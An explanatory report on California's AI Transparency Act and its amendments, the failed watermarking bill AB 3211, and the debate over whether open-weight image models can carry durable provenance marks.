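# California's AI Transparency Act and the dispute over watermarks and open-model hosting

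## What does the California AI Transparency Act require?

The California AI Transparency Act is a state consumer-protection law about the origin of digital media. It requires producers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on the images, video and audio their systems make, and to give the public a free tool to read the marks. From 2027 it also applies to large online platforms, and from 2028 to makers of cameras and phones. Its author is Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator who represents much of Silicon Valley. Maxwell (2026) reported in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* that Becker wrote it because people had already used AI content for election misinformation, scams and abusive deepfakes.

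Provenance data, which includes metadata and watermarks, is any information about where a piece of content came from and how it changed afterwards. Metadata is descriptive information that travels with a file, such as the camera model and time of a photograph. A watermark is a set of small changes to the pixels or sound that people do not notice but software can detect. A screenshot copies the pixels but not the metadata, so a watermark can survive when the metadata is lost.

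A manifest disclosure is a label that anyone can see or hear, while a latent disclosure is origin information that software can read but people do not readily see. The leading standard for latent disclosures is Content Credentials, from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Software that supports the standard records a file's origin and edit history, then signs the record cryptographically so that later tampering breaks the signature. Eddan Katz of Encypher, a company that verifies AI content, described such data as a "tamper-proof nutrition label" in KALW's *Landmark AI transparency law takes effect in California* (2026). "Tamper-evident", the word used in Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), is more exact, because a signature makes a forged record detectable but does not stop anyone from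 deleting the record.

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Its maker cannot control what a copy does on someone else's computer, and much of the later argument about the Act depends on this fact.

### How the law reached its present form

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the original bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024), on 19 September 2024. It applied only to systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users and set a start date of 1 January 2026. On 13 October 2025, Newsom approved a second bill, by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) moved the start to 2 August 2026 and added the duties for platforms and capture devices, as well as one for sites that host downloadable models.

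The new date matched the start of the European Union's transparency rules for AI content. According to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026), the delay helped coordinate the two sets of rules and gave companies more time to build the technology.

By then Becker had already introduced SB 1000, on 9 February 2026, to correct the law before it took effect. He drafted it as an urgency statute, which needs a two-thirds vote and applies on signature, but it still missed that deadline. The Assembly passed it 72–0 on 25 August and the Senate agreed 40–0 two days later, according to the legislative record published by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters (2026). Newsom signed it on 30 September as Chapter 861 of the Statutes of 2026.

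The older text, with its user threshold and visible-label option, therefore governed for 59 days. SB 1000 ends any suit filed during that period over conduct that the new text permits. For example, a city attorney who sued in September because a provider offered no visible label could not continue the case.

### What a provider must put in the file

A covered provider is now any person or company that creates, codes or otherwise produces a GenAI system that the public can access in California, regardless of how many people use it.

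The definition of a GenAI system includes systems that write text, but the marking duties cover only images, video and audio. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* noted this about the August version, and SB 1000 did not change it. A text-only chatbot's output therefore needs no marking, but the maker of a chatbot that also generates images must mark the images. The state of the technology may explain why text is excluded. The June analysis of SB 1000, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), noted progress on watermarking standards for images and video but called the question of how to watermark text "far less clear".

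SB 942 required each latent disclosure to convey four items. SB 1000 added a fifth, which took effect immediately, and a sixth, which takes effect in 2029. The table lists these items with example values for a hypothetical case in which a user asks a company called Lantern Images to generate a picture of a flooded street in Sacramento.

| Item | Required by | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's name | SB 942 | Lantern Images |
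| System's name and version | SB 942 | Lantern Draw 3.1 |
| Time and date | SB 942 | 5 December 2026, 14:30 |
| Unique identifier | SB 942 | LD-7F3A-2291 |
| Whether the system created or altered the content | SB 1000 | Created |
| Whether the system is primarily assistive technology | SB 1000, from 1 January 2029 | Not yet due |

Lantern can write these values into the file or link from the file to a permanent web page that holds them. Either way, the disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", work with Lantern's verification tool, and comply or interoperate with widely recognised industry standards. These requirements apply only to the extent that they are technically feasible, which affects how they apply to open-weight models.

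The fifth item accompanies a wider duty to mark content. SB 942 required latent marks in content that a system created, and SB 1000 extends the requirement to content that a system altered. A real photograph from which an AI editor has erased a bystander now needs a disclosure. The statute exempts a list of minor modifications, which are routine photo and sound edits such as cropping, resizing, sharpening, changing colour or contrast, converting to another file format and removing background noise. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group that broadly supported the bill, asked the legislature to describe these techniques more precisely. The final list still only names them, and it sets no limit on how much of a picture can be cropped, although a crop can change what the picture seems to show.

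### Checking a picture

Lantern must offer a free disclosure verification tool, so that a reader who doubts the picture of the flooded street after seeing it in a neighbourhood group can check it. The reader uploads the file or pastes a link to it, and the tool finds the latent disclosure and displays the origin data. Other software must also be able to query the tool, so that a newsroom, for instance, can use it without visiting Lantern's website. SB 1000 lets a provider send users to a third party's tool instead of building its own, provided that the tool meets the same requirements, can read the provider's marks and is easy to find from within the generator. This is probably the bill's most useful concession for a small developer.

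SB 942 had called the same thing an "AI detection tool", which overstated what it has to do. The tool only has to establish whether a file came from its provider's system, and it does this by reading a record the system left, not by judging how the picture looks. Becker told KQED before the start date that anyone would be able to put a file into a verifier such as C2PA's and determine whether it is AI-generated. This is right for positive results, since a valid record is good evidence that a named system made the picture. An empty result shows very little, because the file could be an authentic photograph, an image from before August 2026, the output of a provider that ignores the law, or an image whose marks somebody has removed.

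The tool also may not display personal information found in a file unless the person concerned has expressly agreed, after a warning that the information cannot be recalled from copies already in circulation. The Senate's analysts had attribution in mind for this exception, such as when an artist wants a name attached to the work. A provider may not collect or keep personal data from the tool's users, or from the files they submit, beyond what it strictly needs to comply with the law, though it may keep the contact details of users who choose to hear from it.

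### Penalties and exemptions

The penalty is $5,000 per violation. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue to collect it, and recovers legal fees if the suit succeeds. Piedmont Exedra's report named district attorneys as enforcers, but the statute does not. Each day that a provider, large platform or device manufacturer fails to comply is a separate violation. If Lantern ran its generator without latent disclosures for 30 days, and a court counted one violation a day, the penalty would be 30 × $5,000, or $150,000.

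That figure is probably a minimum, because it is unclear from the text whether each unmarked picture is a separate violation. If a court decided that it was, the penalty for a thousand pictures would be $5 million. Even at one violation a day, the penalty is serious for a lone developer but trivial for a large company, and this difference matters more now that the law covers both. The legislature does not seem to have expected many cases. The Assembly's fiscal analysts predicted only "potential minor costs" to the state's Department of Justice. When the law took effect in August, neither Meta nor Google answered Piedmont Exedra's questions about whether they were complying.

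SB 1000 narrowed the entertainment exemption in SB 942, which had covered products that provide exclusively "non-user-generated video game, television, streaming, movie, or interactive experiences". The text that Newsom signed exempts only video games, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports. A film studio or streaming service that offers the public a generative system can therefore no longer rely on the exemption. The Assembly committee wrote in June that the bill would leave the exemption unchanged, which was true until the Assembly amended the bill again on 21 August.

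The second exemption is temporary. It began with a letter of 9 June from Disability Rights California, a legal advocacy organisation, which asked for an exemption for audio-based assistive technology. People with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy may use AI voice tools to speak at work, in public debate and in private conversation. The organisation argued that marking this speech as AI-generated would misdescribe words a person had composed, and could reveal the speaker's disability to strangers.

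Becker feared that bad actors would abuse an outright exemption, and at first proposed only that the latent disclosure state whether the system is primarily assistive. This did little to address the privacy objection, because such a mark comes close to revealing the user's disability. Under the final text, the Act does not apply to systems designed primarily as assistive technology until 1 January 2029. A provider that falsely claims this status faces a penalty of $50,000 for each day of violation, ten times the ordinary amount. When the exemption lapses, the sixth item in the table becomes compulsory, so the privacy concern will return unless the legislature acts first.

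### Why the threshold and the visible label went

Becker and committee staff gave different reasons for removing the million-user threshold. In a statement printed in the May floor analysis, Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), Becker argued that the duty could extend to every publicly available system because current provenance standards are cheap to implement compared with the cost of developing a model. In April, Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) explained that the change would bring in people who download and modify open-source systems. Under the old rule, someone who altered a popular image model and released it to a few thousand users had no duties under the act. Becker's cost argument is weakest for this group, since a person who adapts a free model has spent little on developing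 it.

Becker also complained that SB 942 did not require marks to be consistent or interoperable with widely adopted standards, while platforms would have to read only marks that were. This somewhat overstates the gap, because SB 942 did call for consistency with "widely accepted industry standards". SB 1000 now defines provenance data by reference to the published specifications of a standards-setting body, so platforms should be able to read the marks that providers embed.

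The visible label was more contentious. SB 942 had only required providers to offer it, and users could decline. Becker opposed even this requirement, arguing that labels create a "binary signal" that leads viewers to take unlabelled content as authentic and labelled content as suspect, with or without good reason. The Senate analysts added that such labels would be easy to fake. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, relayed reports that offenders on the dark web label real child sexual abuse material as AI-generated, hoping that investigators will turn to other files first.

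CITED objected in a letter to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee. It said that visible labels are the most accessible way for consumers to see quickly where content comes from, and that their usefulness outweighs the risk of misleading people "in the vast majority of use cases". It also noted that Washington State had just adopted HB 1170, a law modeled on California's that includes the visible label.

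CITED has the stronger arguments on part of this dispute. Invisible marks can also be faked. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described how someone can run a genuine picture through a generator and get back the same picture with an AI watermark, which can then be used to discredit real evidence. The binary signal will also return in January, when large platforms have to show users what the marks contain. This will make up for much of the lost label on those platforms, but it won't help with files that arrive by email, because recipients will have to suspect a file before they check it.

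TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, welcomed the removal of what it called "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements." It also asked for an exemption for business customers, arguing that a provider cannot know what they generate, and for permission to use limited operational data to maintain and improve the verification tools. It wanted licensees to be responsible for their own compliance, without developers having to monitor them. The final text has no business exemption and keeps the strict limit on data, but it grants much of TechNet's request on licensees through a notice procedure that puts duties on them directly.

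### Platforms and capture devices

AB 853 sets rules for large platforms because marks are of little use if social networks delete them on upload. From 1 January 2027, the rules apply to any social media, file-sharing or mass messaging platform, or stand-alone search engine, that distributes other people's content and has had more than two million unique monthly users in the preceding 12 months. These platforms must detect standard-compliant provenance data, show users whether a generative system or a capture device made the content, name the system or device, and let users inspect the details.

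AB 2713, a companion bill also by Wicks, has already revised these duties. It became law on the same day as SB 1000, and CalMatters (2026) lists it as Chapter 856. AB 853 had given platforms three ways to let users inspect provenance data, one of which was to let them download the content with the data attached. Copyright owners objected that this would help piracy. Under AB 2713, platforms that choose this option provide only the provenance data, in a format that is hard to attach to unrelated content. The bill also covers both data inside a file and data "associated with" it, and confirms that platforms can ignore marks that do not comply or interoperate with the recognised standards. An early draft would have raised the general penalty to $5,500, but Wicks dropped the increase.

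AB 853 forbade platforms to knowingly remove provenance data from content that users upload or that the platform distributes, and AB 2713 also extends the ban to downloads. The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), which announced that day's signings, lists a measure "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark", which appears to be this one. The rule is much narrower than that description. It applies only to large platforms that knowingly remove the data when preserving it is technically feasible. A private user who strips the data from a picture before posting it doesn't break any rule in the Act.

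From 2028, the Act also requires new capture devices to mark authentic recordings. This duty applies to cameras, phones and voice recorders that a manufacturer first produces for sale in California on or after 1 January of that year, wherever they are made. These devices must embed a latent disclosure by default and give their owners the option of including the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time of recording. The rule does not cover older devices, so for years after 2028 many genuine photographs will carry no mark.

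## Why did AB 3211 split the technology industry and fail?

The duties that AB 853 placed on platforms and camera manufacturers in 2025 first appeared in AB 3211, which Wicks introduced on 16 February 2024. CITED sponsored the bill, which in California means the group backed it from the start and campaigned for it. AB 3211 would have regulated AI makers, large platforms, camera manufacturers and model-hosting sites in a single law. By late August, OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft supported it, and four business associations still opposed it. The bill failed without a Senate vote, and no reason is on record.

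### What the bill asked for

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) describes a three-step plan in which AI makers would label their output as fake, cameras would label recordings as real, and large platforms would show users both labels. The committee saw "no real alternative" because nobody could build a tool that identifies AI content perfectly, but it warned of technical and legal hurdles at every step.

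The 10 June text of AB 3211, the California Legislature's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), required AI makers to put an "imperceptible and maximally indelible" watermark in images, video, audio and text. The bill defined this as one designed to be as hard to remove as possible, using state-of-the-art techniques and relevant industry standards. It also required makers to publish a decoder, hire outside experts to try to remove or forge the marks, and report any serious failure to the state's Department of Technology within 96 hours.

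AB 3211 would have required platforms with at least a million Californian users to label content and detect AI content that carried no mark. Manufacturers would have had to offer a watermark on new cameras and recorders and update older devices where feasible. The duties on AI makers would have begun on 1 February 2025, about four months after the governor's deadline for signing bills.

The maximum penalty was $1 million or 5% of global annual revenue, whichever was greater. The Assembly committee calculated that a single violation could have cost Meta $6.7 billion, based on its 2023 revenue of $134 billion.

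### What the amendments changed

Wicks first made concessions on timing and penalties. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), she agreed in June to delay every duty to 1 July 2026 and to cap penalties at $50,000 per violation, or $500,000 for intentional or grossly negligent ones. Amendments of 22 August narrowed and restructured the bill, and another set the next day cut the caps to $25,000 and $100,000. Meta's maximum penalty for one violation had by then fallen by a factor of 67,000 since April.

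The final text, the California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), also relaxed the technical standard. Provenance data now had to be "difficult to remove or disassociate", taking into account its accuracy, content quality and industry standards. Metadata, digital signatures and digital fingerprints (values that identify identical or similar files) now counted as well as watermarks. The definitions no longer mentioned text. The marking duty applied only to systems that could make realistic fakes of people, places, objects or events.

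The revised bill also dropped the 96-hour reports, although makers still had to test their marks and send the full results to the Department of Technology. Platforms no longer had to look for unmarked AI content, and the threshold for covering them rose to two million monthly Californian users. However, they had to label any upload without readable provenance data "unknown provenance", and add their own name and the publication date to everything they published.

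### Why OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft supported it

The words "unworkable" and "overly burdensome" came from BSA, also known as the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include all three companies. Some reports, such as PetaPixel's *Adobe and OpenAI Support California Bill Requiring Labels on AI Images* (2024), attributed the words to the companies themselves and described their support as a change of mind. BSA's *US* (2024) dates the group's letter to 9 April, a week before the Assembly committee proposed rewriting the bill. ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* explains that BSA objected partly to the tight deadlines for reporting watermark failures, which Wicks later dropped, but did not reject watermarks as such.

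Neither the three companies nor BSA appears among the registered opponents in the April and June committee analyses or the August floor analysis. The companies are therefore better described as backing a much weaker bill than as reversing their position.

The floor analysis in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024) lists OpenAI and Adobe, but not Microsoft, as supporters as of 25 August. Digimarc and Steg.AI, which sell watermarking technology, had also joined the list since June. The evidence for Microsoft's support is a letter that TechCrunch saw, which Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill*.

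OpenAI explained its support for AB 3211 in a letter to Wicks from Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. Tong (2024) reports in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* that the company considered provenance requirements important, especially in an election year. Kwon wrote that new technology and standards could help people "avoid confusion between human-generated and photorealistic AI-generated content". At the time, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required some AI developers to test their models for safety.

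The August text also suited these companies' existing practices. All three belonged to C2PA, and OpenAI had announced that it would attach C2PA metadata to images from ChatGPT and DALL-E 3. Unlike the June text, which required a watermark, the August text accepted signed metadata, so OpenAI could probably have complied by extending what it already did. A regulator might still have objected that metadata is not "difficult to remove".

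### Why other industry groups still opposed it

TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and NetChoice opposed the bill from April until it failed. In a joint letter of 11 June, the four associations argued that California should wait for federal standards, which President Biden had asked the Commerce Department to develop (TechNet, 2024). They called watermarks for text nearly impossible and noted that researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every available watermarking method and inserted false marks into images. They also objected that a platform could mark the output of its own AI tools but could not reliably recognise output from other tools.

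The associations compared the penalties with those in AB 2839, an election bill from the same year. Under that bill, someone who deliberately distributed a deceptive video of a candidate would have owed damages, while a platform that had tried to comply with AB 3211 could have faced a penalty of 5% of its revenue. The argument was strong in June, but the August caps on penalties largely resolved the objection.

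TechNet (2024) sent a second joint letter on 26 August, which acknowledged progress but still opposed the bill. It argued that platforms might soon be able to detect and attach provenance data for images, but not for video or audio. This objection was weaker against the new text, because a platform that could not feasibly read a mark would only have had to apply the "unknown provenance" label. The letter's warning about notification fatigue was more persuasive. Most photographs in 2026 would have carried no provenance data, so the label would have appeared on a large share of ordinary uploads and users would probably have learned to ignore it.

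The associations also said that only a handful of cameras could embed provenance data. They suggested requiring each manufacturer to offer one such product instead of changing every device. They also wanted the right to redact test results and an exemption from public-records requests, because a full report on how to defeat a watermark would help an attacker. The final text protected trade secrets but granted neither request.

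Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, opposed the bill for different reasons. It wanted Wicks to focus on particularly troublesome content and use more technology-neutral language. In April it had offered to support the bill if she amended it, but by June it opposed the bill.

Companies split partly according to how much work the bill would require of them. OpenAI and Adobe made generators but did not run large social networks, so most of the platform duties would have fallen on other companies. Microsoft fits this explanation less well, because it owns LinkedIn and the search engine Bing.

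### Would it have banned open image models?

The March version prohibited distributing open-source systems whose watermarking could be removed, which the Assembly committee described as "effectively banning the release of open-source GenAI systems in California". The committee proposed deleting the clause, pointing out that many small businesses build on such systems because training their own is too expensive.

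The April replacement text still said that sites offering AI systems for download could not "make available a generative AI system that does not place maximally indelible watermarks" in its output. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* warned that this could seriously hamper open-weight models. Depending on how the definitions were read, the clause could affect Hugging Face, the main site where developers download such models. Hyperdimensional's *California's Other Big AI Bill* made the same critique.

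Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read the bill as a ban on existing image and text models. He noted that the watermark standard was much higher than "reasonable care", since neither cost nor loss of quality was technically a factor. He quoted an exception that let older systems stay available if the maker either published a decoder that recognised the system's output with 99% accuracy or proved that the system could not produce content people would mistake for authentic. But Wicks had already removed this exception on 10 June, so the bill was harder on existing models than the quotation suggested.

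The objection was largely correct about the June text. Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI released in 2022, almost certainly fell short of the standard, because anyone who downloads such a model can leave out a separate marking step. Open-weight language models faced an even bigger problem, since the clause also covered text, which had no established watermarking method. Makers of future image models had a better defence. The standard required only that a watermark be "as difficult to remove as possible", so a maker who built in the best one available could have claimed to meet it.

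The objection is much weaker against the August text, which barred sites from offering a system that "does not allow a GenAI provider, to the greatest extent possible," to apply provenance data, either directly or with another company's technology. The system had to permit marking but no longer had to apply the mark itself. Almost any open-weight image model would comply, because a developer can add software that marks each picture after the model generates it. But the amended clause covered more sites, because it applied to any site that made a system available for use, not only for download.

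The final bill was still a serious problem for people who make open-weight models. It required them to apply provenance data to content from any system they made available, with no exception for copies running on other people's computers. The requirement applied however few users a system had. A hobbyist who substantially modified an image model and published the result could have faced a penalty of up to $25,000 for an unintentional violation.

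### How the bill died

The Assembly passed AB 3211 by 62–0 on 22 May, with 18 members not voting. Three Senate committees then approved it, by 8–2, 10–2 and 4–2. Becker, SB 942's author, voted for it in the last, Appropriations, on 15 August. In those committees, 17 different senators had voted for the bill and four against. It needed 21 votes to pass the full Senate.

That vote never took place. CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024) records the last action, on 31 August, as "Ordered to inactive file at the request of Senator Gonzalez." The inactive file is for bills that a house has set aside. The legislative session ended that day, so the bill could not return.

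The official history does not record why Gonzalez made the request. The CCIA, which opposed the bill, later wrote that the bill's breadth and complexity would have made it hard to implement on a large scale, but this was a judgement of the bill, not an account of the decision. Lack of time may have been a reason, since senators had only eight days to study the final text. Cost may have been another. The Appropriations Committee warned of "tens of millions of dollars annually" for the Department of Technology, although the department's own itemised estimate came to about $3.1 million a year after the first year.

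The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the same four associations as opponents of SB 942, but Newsom signed that bill less than three weeks after AB 3211 died. Industry opposition alone therefore does not explain why AB 3211 failed. The table compares the two bills and shows what AB 853 added to SB 942 the following year.

| Duty | AB 3211, final text | SB 942, as signed | AB 853 |
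|---|---|---|---|
| AI makers covered | Any whose system can make realistic fakes | Those with over one million monthly users | Unchanged |
| Hidden marks | Difficult to remove or disassociate | Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where feasible | Unchanged |
| Free checking tool | Yes | Yes | Unchanged |
| Tests of the marks, reported to the state | Yes | No | No |
| Large platforms | Label all uploads that have marks or lack them | None | Show marks that follow industry standards, from 2027 |
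| Cameras and phones | Option to mark, with updates for older devices | None | Marks by default on new devices, from 2028 |
| Hosting sites | Offer only systems that allow marking | None | New duty from 2027 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $25,000, or $100,000 if intentional or grossly negligent | $5,000 | $5,000 |

SB 942 passed even though it required more durable marks than the final AB 3211 did, so a strict standard was evidently not enough to defeat a bill. The clearest difference between the two is that SB 942 imposed no requirements on platforms, camera makers or hosting sites.

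Wicks included all three groups again in AB 853, which CITED also sponsored. In 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 942 and AB 853 together as following the same three-step plan it had seen in AB 3211. AB 853 did not require platforms to use the "unknown provenance" label or add data to everything they publish. It also left out AB 3211's general ban on tools made mainly to remove marks deceptively. Its revised hosting clause bars sites from knowingly offering systems that do not make the required disclosures.

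## Can the labelling survive once anyone can copy and change the model?

Marks on AI-generated pictures survive cropping and compression better than changes to the model. Anyone who runs a downloaded image model can switch off most kinds of marking and weaken the remaining kind by training the model further, so it is unclear whether the maker of an open-weight model can meet the Act's standard. The same problem underlies the dispute over what a maker must do when a licensee removes the marks.

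### Where the mark comes from

The software around an image model writes metadata after the model produces the picture. A company that runs the model on its own servers controls that software, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them with a program that writes no metadata. The maker also cannot include its private key for signing Content Credentials in a public download, because anyone could then sign false records in its name. Each person who runs a copy would need their own key.

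A separate program can also add a watermark to the finished picture. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models, use an open-source library for this in some of their models, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025). The library runs as an ordinary step in the code, so anyone who runs the downloaded model can remove it.

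A watermark trained into the weights is harder to avoid, because the model produces it along with the picture. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes a short round of extra training for the decoder, the part of an image model that turns its internal representation into pixels, so that every picture it produces carries the mark. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) describes how to mark the internal representations a model trains on, so that it learns to generate marked ones. These marks were as resistant to image edits as those of the watermarking tool from which the model had learned. However, anyone who has the weights can still retrain the model.

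A built-in watermark also cannot carry everything the Act requires. It normally repeats one short message in every picture. An experiment in *Watermarking across Modalities* used 16 bits, which allow 65,536 different messages. That is enough to identify a model, but a fixed message cannot record when a picture was made or give it its own identifier. Those details have to come from the surrounding software, which the user controls.

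### How long watermarks last

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June 2026 that screenshots, file compression and editing programs can strip watermarks "relatively easily". That is true of metadata, but the best watermarks are harder to remove. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, lists Stable Signature, a decoder-based method, as more than 90% accurate after a 90% crop, and Google's SynthID-Image as more than 99% accurate after common edits.

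Further training of the model is a harder test, and it need not be an attack. People routinely fine-tune image models, or train them a little more, on pictures of a particular person or style. *AngelFingerprint* (2026), which builds a watermark into an image-editing version of Stable Diffusion 3, includes a test case in which a user adapts the model to a few personal pictures without knowing that the watermark exists. The methods in an earlier paper, *Robustness of Watermarking on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), resisted direct attempts to evade detection but not attacks that fine-tuned the model.

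Fine-tuning can quickly weaken a language model's watermark, as experiments show, although the Act does not require marks in text. In *OpenMarkX* (2025), the watermark detector initially caught 92% of marked text and wrongly flagged 1% of other text. After 300 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics problems, the two reported detection scores were 0.70 and 0.43. After 1,500 steps they were 0.37 and 0.17, while competing methods scored at most 0.23 and 0.08.

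*OpenStamp* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model on instructions can weaken the watermark in its answers to instructions while leaving it strong in general text. Crude attempts to remove a watermark can also damage the model itself. In an *OpenStamp* experiment, a language model still predicted text very badly after one layer was discarded and a replacement was trained on 800 million tokens (words or parts of words).

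*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* concludes that no watermark is secure against a dedicated opponent with full access to the model. Watermarks can still be useful, because many people who share AI pictures have no reason to remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares watermarks and metadata to fingerprints in criminal investigations, which are useful even though people can remove or tamper with them.

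Deleted metadata is harder to deal with. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that to deter deletion, a checker would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious, which works only if authentic pictures carry metadata too.

### How many generators mark their pictures

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators before either the Act or the EU's marking rules applied. They made at least two pictures with each, one from the neutral prompt "A PhD student" and one from a request for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files, documentation and any available code for machine-readable marks, and found them in 19 generators (38%), including some that marked only part of their output.

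| Type of generator | Tested | With machine-readable marks |
|---|---|---|
| Companies running their own model | 10 | 8 |
| Apps connected to another company's model | 15 | 6 |
| Models and apps on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 |
| Apps using others' models under their own brand | 15 | 3 |

Five of the ten Hugging Face entries were trial windows on the pages of popular downloadable models, including versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, and none of the five marked its pictures. Six generators in the study added the watermark from the library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use, without telling users. The researchers could not detect that watermark in many other generators built on the two companies' models. Marks therefore went missing in ordinary commercial products, which can happen without any intent to deceive. These results show what companies did voluntarily before the law took effect,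 and the share of generators that mark their images may have risen since.

Viewers may not see a label even when a file carries a mark. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded content from ten popular generators to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals, and often stripped the signals afterwards. The Act will restrict this stripping from January 2027.

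### What does "technically feasible" excuse?

SB 942 set separate feasibility conditions for the information in a mark and for the mark's durability, and it also limited the information requirement to what was "reasonable". SB 1000 applies one condition, "to the extent it is technically feasible", to the whole marking duty and drops the word "reasonable", so cost is no longer an explicit excuse. The new text leaves open what a maker must do when no available mark is "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as is the case with open-weight models.

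The clause may excuse makers from requirements that the technology cannot meet. If so, the maker of an open-weight model would have to build in the most durable mark available and supply software that adds the other items by default. It would not break the law merely because a skilled user could remove them.

Other parts of the Act support this interpretation. The licensee rules cover "a copy or modified version" of a system, so the legislature evidently expected makers to give others copies they could change. The separate duty on hosting platforms would make little sense if no downloadable image model could comply. SB 1000's findings also refer to information "resilient to common transformations to the extent technically feasible", a much lower standard than resisting an expert who has the weights.

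Under a stricter interpretation, a maker that gives up control of its model by publishing it cannot use that loss of control as an excuse. Marking the model was feasible, because the company could have kept it on its own servers and controlled the marking there. On this view, an open-weight image model cannot comply, and its maker could owe $5,000 for every day it remains public. Senate committee staff gave a reason for removing the user threshold that offers some support for this view. They wanted to cover people who modify open-source systems, and a generous excuse would exempt many of those people again.

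Courts will probably prefer the more lenient interpretation. The words "to the extent" suggest that the duty covers only what the technology allows, and the strict view would turn a labelling law into a ban on open image models. The committee analyses of SB 1000 do not mention such an aim, and the bill had no registered opposition. But a maker who published weights with no marking when a workable method existed would find it hard to rely on the clause.

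The clause also covers only the marks, so a maker of open weights must still offer a disclosure verification tool. The maker can rely on a third party's tool only if people can reach it "through the user interface" of the generator. A file of weights has no user interface, so someone who publishes only the weights may not be able to use this option.

### Three versions of the licence rule

The legislature has tried three ways of dealing with a licensee who removes the marking. SB 942 required the provider to revoke the licence within 96 hours. As introduced in February 2026, SB 1000 would have cut this to 48 hours, but Becker changed it to 72 in June. The June draft also limited the duty to "identifiable" licensees and clarified that providers need not monitor licensees. The Assembly committee wrote that the new wording would make the rule compatible with common licensing practices. The June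 wording still required providers to terminate the licence, and the Assembly replaced it on 21 August with what its analysts called a "notice-and-cure" procedure.

| | SB 942 | SB 1000, June draft | SB 1000, as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| When granting the licence | Require the licensee by contract to keep the marking capability | Require compliance and reserve the right to end the licence | Notify the licensee of its duties under the Act |
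| On learning that a licensee has broken the rules by changing the system | Revoke within 96 hours | Terminate within 72 hours | Terminate or send a notice within 72 hours |
| What the licensee must do | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or offering it, including modified copies | After a notice, comply or stop, and report which within 96 hours |
| If the licensee does not report doing either | No further step | No further step | Provider reports the licensee to the Attorney General |

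Suppose Lantern Images, the hypothetical company behind the flooded-street picture, licenses its model to a developer, who removes the labelling and puts the altered generator on a public website. If Lantern learns of this at 9 a.m. on Monday, 7 December 2026, it has until 9 a.m. on Thursday, 10 December, to terminate the licence or send a notice.

If the notice arrives at that last moment, the developer has until 9 a.m. on Monday, 14 December, to restore the marking or stop using and offering the model, and to tell Lantern which it did. The two periods total 168 hours (72 + 96), or one week, and weekends count. If Lantern hears nothing, or hears that the developer has done neither, it must report the developer to the Attorney General, but the Act sets no deadline for that report. Under SB 942, Lantern would have had to revoke the licence by 9 a.m. on Friday, 11 December, even if the developer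 had already repaired the model.

Terminating the licence is simpler for Lantern, but it gives the state less power over the licensee. Only a licensee who "receives a notice" has to comply or stop and then report back. The final text also dropped the earlier rule that a licensee must stop using the system once the provider ends the licence, so Lantern would have to enforce the termination itself.

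The developer would still not escape the Act, because putting an altered generator on a public website has probably made it a covered provider in its own right, subject to the daily penalty. A licensee who uses an altered model only in private can still owe $5,000 as a "violator" for ignoring a notice, but the clause that counts each day separately does not mention licensees. SB 1000 also removed a clause that let public lawyers seek a court order against licensees. If someone downloads the weights anonymously, Lantern has no identifiable licensee to notify and no duty to look for one.

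### Do open licences allow termination?

GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, publicly objected to the June draft in a joint letter with Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs and Mozilla, the company behind the Firefox browser. In a post about the letter on 23 June, GitHub argued that open-source licences are perpetual and irrevocable so that developers can safely build on one another's work, and that a duty to revoke them would create uncertainty for everyone whose work depends on them. The coalition also considered the duty unnecessary because the law already applied directly to developers who modify and deploy AI systems.

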